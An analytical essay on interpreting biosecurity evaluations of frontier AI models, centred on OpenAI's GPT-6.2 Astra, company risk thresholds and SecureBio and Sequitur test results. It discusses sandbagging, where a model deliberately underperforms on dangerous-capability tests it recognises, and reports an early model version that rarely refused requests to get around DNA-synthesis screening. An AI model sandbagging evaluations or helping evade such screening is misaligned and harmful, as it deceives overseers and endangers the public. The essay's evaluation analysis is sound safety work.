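The best evidence that a test reflects a real skill would come from people who followed the model's advice in a laboratory and succeeded. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment with a real weapon, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar techniques, as Hong and colleagues did in their trial with novices. Such a trial reveals more about misuse the closer its techniques are to those a weapon would require, but outsiders often can't check this because the comparison would be sensitive.

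To find out whether attackers lack the skill, researchers need some idea of who the attackers would be and where they would get stuck. The main evidence is past attempts and the judgement of biosecurity specialists. The expert baselines in most benchmarks are much less useful here, because a model that beats experts at troubleshooting doesn't show that novices fail because they lack troubleshooting advice.

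Suppose that 100 groups want to cause harm. Five already have everything they need, 15 lack only the skill that a test measures, and 80 also lack something a model can't provide, such as money or equipment. A model that supplied the skill perfectly would raise the number of capable groups from five to 20. If two groups instead of 15 lacked only that skill, the same model with the same score would raise the number from five to seven.

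Evidence about safeguards has to come from testers who try hard to get around them in the version that people can use. Even if a model refuses 100 out of 100 different hazardous requests, its true failure rate could be about 3%. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 46% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and developers can ban users who keep trying, but attackers can learn from each refusal.

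Finally, researchers need to compare what people achieve with the model and without it, and the result depends on what other tools are available. If people can already download a slightly weaker model for free, with no working safeguards, a new model behind strong filters may add little to the risk, however well it scores. The same model might add a lot compared with a world without language models.

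### The companies' thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry, High and Critical, and Anthropic has two, CB-1 and CB-2. The descriptions of OpenAI's levels below follow the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Level | Who could get help | What the model could help with |
|---|---|---|
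| OpenAI: High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI: Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole process through connected equipment |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Producing known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
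| Anthropic: CB-2 | Better-resourced groups with expert support | Producing new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |

OpenAI's High level is roughly equivalent to CB-1, and the part of its Critical level about new threats is roughly equivalent to CB-2. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so the fact that earlier chatbots already gave similar help isn't enough to keep a model below High.

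All four definitions concern what people could do with a model, or what it could do alone, but most of the available evidence comes from test questions. Classifying a model therefore takes judgement, and a company may act before it is sure. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High when it launched the system in July 2025, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

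The levels are also broad, so two models at the same level may differ greatly in risk. OpenAI put ChatGPT agent at High in July 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level 16 months later, although models became far more capable in between. But a model just above a threshold may be only slightly more capable than one just below it.

### Ruling a danger out

A low score can be more informative than a high one. If a model clearly lacks a skill that an attack requires, it can't supply that skill. An attacker using a model that has the skill may still lack several other things the attack requires.

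Some invented probabilities illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model could give a novice serious help. A model that could give that help would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and one that couldn't would still pass 60% of the time, because the test covers only part of what a novice needs. The table shows how the test result should change the 20% estimate, and how this differs under two other assumptions.

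| Situation | Chance of passing if the model could help | Chance of passing if it couldn't | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful test | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Saturated test | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| Dangerous models often underperform | 70% | 60% | 23% | 16% |

With the useful test, a pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 28%, but a fail lowers it to 3%. Developers therefore have good reason to start with cheap written tests, since a model that fails them badly may not need an expensive trial with people.

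Once leading models all pass, the test loses this value. A fail would still be reassuring, but the chance of seeing one is only about 4%, and a pass barely changes the estimate. The developer then has to find a harder test, gather another kind of evidence or assume that the model has reached the threshold. A report that a model has saturated a biosecurity test usually means that the test can no longer rule out the danger. It doesn't mean that anyone has shown the danger to be real.

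The last row matters because a low score is reassuring only if the test measured the model's full ability. The testers may have used a poor harness, or the model may have refused some questions or deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If a dangerous model fails 30% of the time for such reasons, a failed test lowers the estimate only to 16%.

A low score can also mislead if attackers can get the skill another way, such as by asking a colleague, using a specialised design program or combining two models. Ruling out one route is still worth doing.

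### OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, is a good example of how these inferences work because the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High biological capabilities from those used to assess Critical ones, and lists further assessments as informational. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry, and Critical only in cybersecurity.

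Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the card in his newsletter thezvi, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High and slightly better overall on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the model deserves the Critical label in biology, but he isn't confident about that.

The slight decline gives OpenAI no reason to lower the classification, because High is a minimum standard that a model can meet while being a little worse than its predecessor. The small gain on the Critical tests is more important because that threshold has not yet been reached. OpenAI says it has begun preparing to cross it and is developing four representative scenarios to guide its safeguards, which suggests the company thinks reaching Critical is a realistic prospect.

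Several of the other assessments are meant to measure skills that written questions miss. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results from 2025 and 2026 that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have memorised them. But 21 is a very small sample. If the test simply counted right and wrong predictions on evenly balanced hypotheses, someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time.

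A model that predicts experimental results well would save any biologist time by helping her choose which ideas to test. An attacker developing something new might benefit in the same way, but one following a known method would have much less use for its predictions.

In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately, since a method can have one without the other. The test is included in a risk assessment because scientific creativity could lead to dangers that are hard to anticipate. OpenAI calls the test a useful proxy, but creativity in writing prediction software may not carry over to devising biological threats.

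Two leading experts in pandemic science tested that kind of creativity more directly. OpenAI gave them a version of the model without safeguards, in a secure setting, and told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. According to Turner, they concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and had difficulty combining known concepts into new threats.

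This is reassuring about novices who hope a model will do their thinking for them, but less so about experts, who could reject bad suggestions, supply missing knowledge and pursue one promising idea over many turns. OpenAI's description of Critical specifically includes help to experts. The exercise also involved only two people. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous, so readers have to rely on a short verdict they can't check.

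Sequitur Research, an outside organisation, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The project, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory, was to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results. The model had to plan the work, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance once it had started.

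According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur found large improvements. Part of the Critical definition concerns a model completing the work without people, and this result bears on that part, so it may matter more than a few points on a virology test. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have, and a simulated instrument may be easier to operate than a real one. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for concerning improvement on this test, and it listed Sequitur's work among the informational assessments rather than the tests for Critical.

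### SecureBio's assessment

SecureBio also tested the model before release. It got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio decided how to test it. SecureBio concluded in its December summary that the model showed "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change".

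GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That is 2.8 times the experts' score but only about 1.05 times GPT-6 Astra's, so GPT-6 Astra already had almost all of the lead over the experts.

Scores rose on some of SecureBio's other knowledge tests and fell on others, so the results are better evidence that the model is about as capable as before than that it is slightly more or less capable.

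SecureBio's tests of longer tasks gave similar results. In ReproBAIT, an agent has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task, so some of its copies worked better than the originals. This skill could help researchers check one another's work. It could also make it harder for developers to control access to a hazardous tool, because an agent could rebuild software they withhold.

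Another test measures whether an agent can get around the checks that companies use to identify hazardous orders for synthetic DNA. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%. By itself, this comparison suggests that the newer model was no more dangerous.

However, SecureBio found that the model had become much more willing to help. The separate filters were off in this test, so only the model's trained refusals could block a request. Earlier versions that SecureBio had tested before release, including GPT-6 Astra, still refused every request, while an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the hazardous material with something harmless and kept helping, but SecureBio warns that the advice might still work with the original material.

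If the model had succeeded at the same rate as the version without safeguards, it would have completed about 68% of the task's requests (0.979 × 0.698), compared with none for GPT-6 Astra. This is a rough upper estimate because the substitutions probably made some answers less useful, but it still shows that the help available from models can change far more than their ability.

OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filters off. The versions with all the public safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the early failure doesn't show what the public could do with the released model. It mattered because an attacker might find a way past the filters, and because OpenAI can turn them off for approved users. In both cases, the model's own refusals are the remaining protection.

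The capability scores alone would not have shown this, because SecureBio's knowledge scores leave out refused answers. As with GPT-Rosalind-6, how much help users get depends on the model's refusals as well as its ability.

### Could the model have been holding back?

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the biology tests and sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did less well than it could have. OpenAI had reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If the model did sandbag, the flat scores would be much less reassuring, as in the last row of the table of probabilities.

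The evidence for this is weak. SecureBio's results aren't what one would expect if the model underperformed whenever a task looked dangerous. The model's scores rose on virology and human pathogens, and fell on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge, which should on average look less dangerous. The slightly lower score on the DNA-screening test fits his suspicion, but a three-point difference could be chance. Sequitur's large gains are harder to reconcile with a general tendency to underperform on biology, although the organisms involved were harmless.

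A better test would use pairs of tasks that require the same technique, one on an obviously sensitive subject and one on an innocent one. If a new model did much better than the old one on the innocent tasks but not on the sensitive ones, and refusals didn't explain the difference, sandbagging would become more likely. Comparing overall scores on different tests can't show this difference.

### The same model on useful science

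OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents the model's scientific ability much more favourably and calls it the best model in the world for scientists. The model scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, at less than a third of the cost. It also set a new high on the Vals Science Index, whose tasks include interpreting real biological data and running experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves.

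A claim that a model is several times better at biology can be true while its risk scores stay flat. If Terminal-Bench-Science still has 70 tasks, a nine-point gain is about six tasks, and some of them may have nothing to do with biology. On MedChemBench, the gain over GPT-6 Astra was only 1.2 points. The model may have become better at managing software and long tasks without gaining much more knowledge of biology.

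OpenAI published these results as evidence of usefulness, but they can still be relevant to risk. Working out how a biological system behaves from a series of experiments is a general research skill that could help with harmful projects as well as good ones. Lower costs could also matter, because a user could afford more attempts. A careful assessor would ask whether would-be attackers lack these skills, rather than classify a test as useful or dangerous based on where its results appear.

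| Assessment | Main skill tested | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests for High | Skills relevant to helping novices | Slightly lower |
| OpenAI's tests for Critical | Skills relevant to new threats or independent work | Slightly higher overall |
| SecureBio's knowledge tests | Answering difficult biology questions | Some higher, some lower |
| Sequitur's simulation | Carrying out a laboratory project | Much better |
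| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a computer | Nine points higher |

No average of these rows would give a risk score, because the rows measure different things and nobody knows how much each skill would change an attacker's chance of success.

Anthropic reached a similar classification for Claude Opus 5.5, which it placed at CB-1 but not CB-2. In SecureBio's chart, Opus 5.5 is level with GPT-6.2 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test. The companies' agreement is some evidence that both models belong in the lower category of concern, but it doesn't independently confirm the real-world risk, because companies using similar tests can make the same mistake.

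### The dispute over benchmarks

Critics object that companies draw conclusions about weapons from tests that are too unlike the work of making one. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that developers' published tests left the actual risk uncertain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) reviewed research on language models and specialised biological design tools. It found that much of this research was speculative or used immature methods, and that the models available at the time didn't appear to pose an immediate risk.

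Models have improved a great deal since then, so the judgement about immediate risk may be out of date. The criticism of the methods has held up better. Someone using Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tests to predict Hong and colleagues' laboratory result would probably have overestimated it.

SecureBio ranks benchmarks below trials with people in a hierarchy of evidence but holds that they are still informative. This seems right. As the table of probabilities illustrates, a poor score can lower the estimated probability of a danger. A sharp rise can show researchers where to run a more expensive study. Benchmarks can also cover every new model, while trials are too slow to do so.

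SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 and delivering its final report, while the laboratory work alone in Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks. Requiring companies to wait for such a trial would delay each release by months, but letting them ignore risks until a trial finds them would leave the public unprotected in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that it was unacceptable to wait and see whether a biological attack occurred before deciding on safeguards. It acknowledged that the need for laboratories and materials is a barrier to attackers, but argued that the barrier isn't absolute. The company therefore planned to introduce protections while it prepared laboratory studies with novices.

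Safeguards also have drawbacks. A filter that blocks harmful questions may also block a vaccine researcher's questions, and she can't always tell whether a refusal reflects a real danger or a crude rule. Restricting powerful tools to approved users favours large institutions that can get approval easily. If companies treat every uncertain result as a reason to add restrictions, it becomes unclear what evidence would lead them to remove one.

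The argument is hard to settle because it can depend on whether the chance that a model makes an attack possible is 1% or 0.1%, and no current benchmark can distinguish the two. As a rough calculation, suppose that an attack would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a safeguard would halve that chance but do one unit of harm through lost research. If the chance is 1%, the safeguard prevents five units of expected harm and is clearly worthwhile, but if it is 0.1%, the safeguard prevents only half a unit, which is less than the harm it does.

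A pandemic could do so much harm that even a very small probability of one would justify expensive protection. But this argument can justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm is large enough, so it can't replace an estimate of how much a particular safeguard helps. Safeguards that a company can relax later and that block few legitimate requests need less evidence than a permanent ban on a whole area of research.

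### Bringing tests closer to the question

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by testing the work that matters for biosecurity. SecureBio researchers did this in ABC-Bench, a benchmark for agents. Agents must produce usable results, such as code for a laboratory robot or pieces of DNA that would join correctly, and software can check many of them. The tasks require both biological knowledge and the ability to use tools over several steps, and experts provide a baseline.

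Code that runs is better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice answer, because a model that can describe a procedure may still write code that doesn't run. Testing steps that biosecurity specialists consider important also makes it more likely that the test measures a skill attackers would need, though the specialists may have chosen the wrong steps.

Agents also change what a user has to know. An agent that controlled a robot could do some of the work that Hong and colleagues' participants did by hand, so the limited gain in that trial may not hold in a well-automated laboratory. But people who could run such a laboratory might already have many of the skills the agent would provide.

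ABC-Bench can't show that a person would succeed in the real world, and tests of a version without safeguards don't measure what help the public would get. Researchers could study both questions by giving novices and trained biologists the public version, asking them to complete harmless projects, and comparing them with people using other resources. They could use the cheaper agent tests to decide which new models to study in another trial with people.

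### Alarm and reassurance

Somebody who wants to cause harm may have no use for most of the analyses in GeneBench-Pro, so a headline like "AI becomes six times better at genetics" can cause alarm about skills that attackers don't need. The result could still be a reason to test related skills that matter more, but it doesn't show that the danger has grown sixfold, or at all.

Conversely, misuse risk can rise even when the overall score hasn't changed. Suppose a model scores three points lower than its predecessor on each of four biosecurity tests and 12 points higher on a fifth. Its average is the same, but if the fifth test measures the one skill that attackers had been unable to get, the new model may be considerably more dangerous.

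Scores on OpenAI's own tests and SecureBio's knowledge tests changed little with GPT-6.2 Astra, but Sequitur found that the model had become much better at running a laboratory project without human help. A plausible headline based only on the first two sets of tests, such as "New model no better at dangerous biology", would have left out that improvement. It is still unknown whether the model would show the same improvement in a real laboratory.
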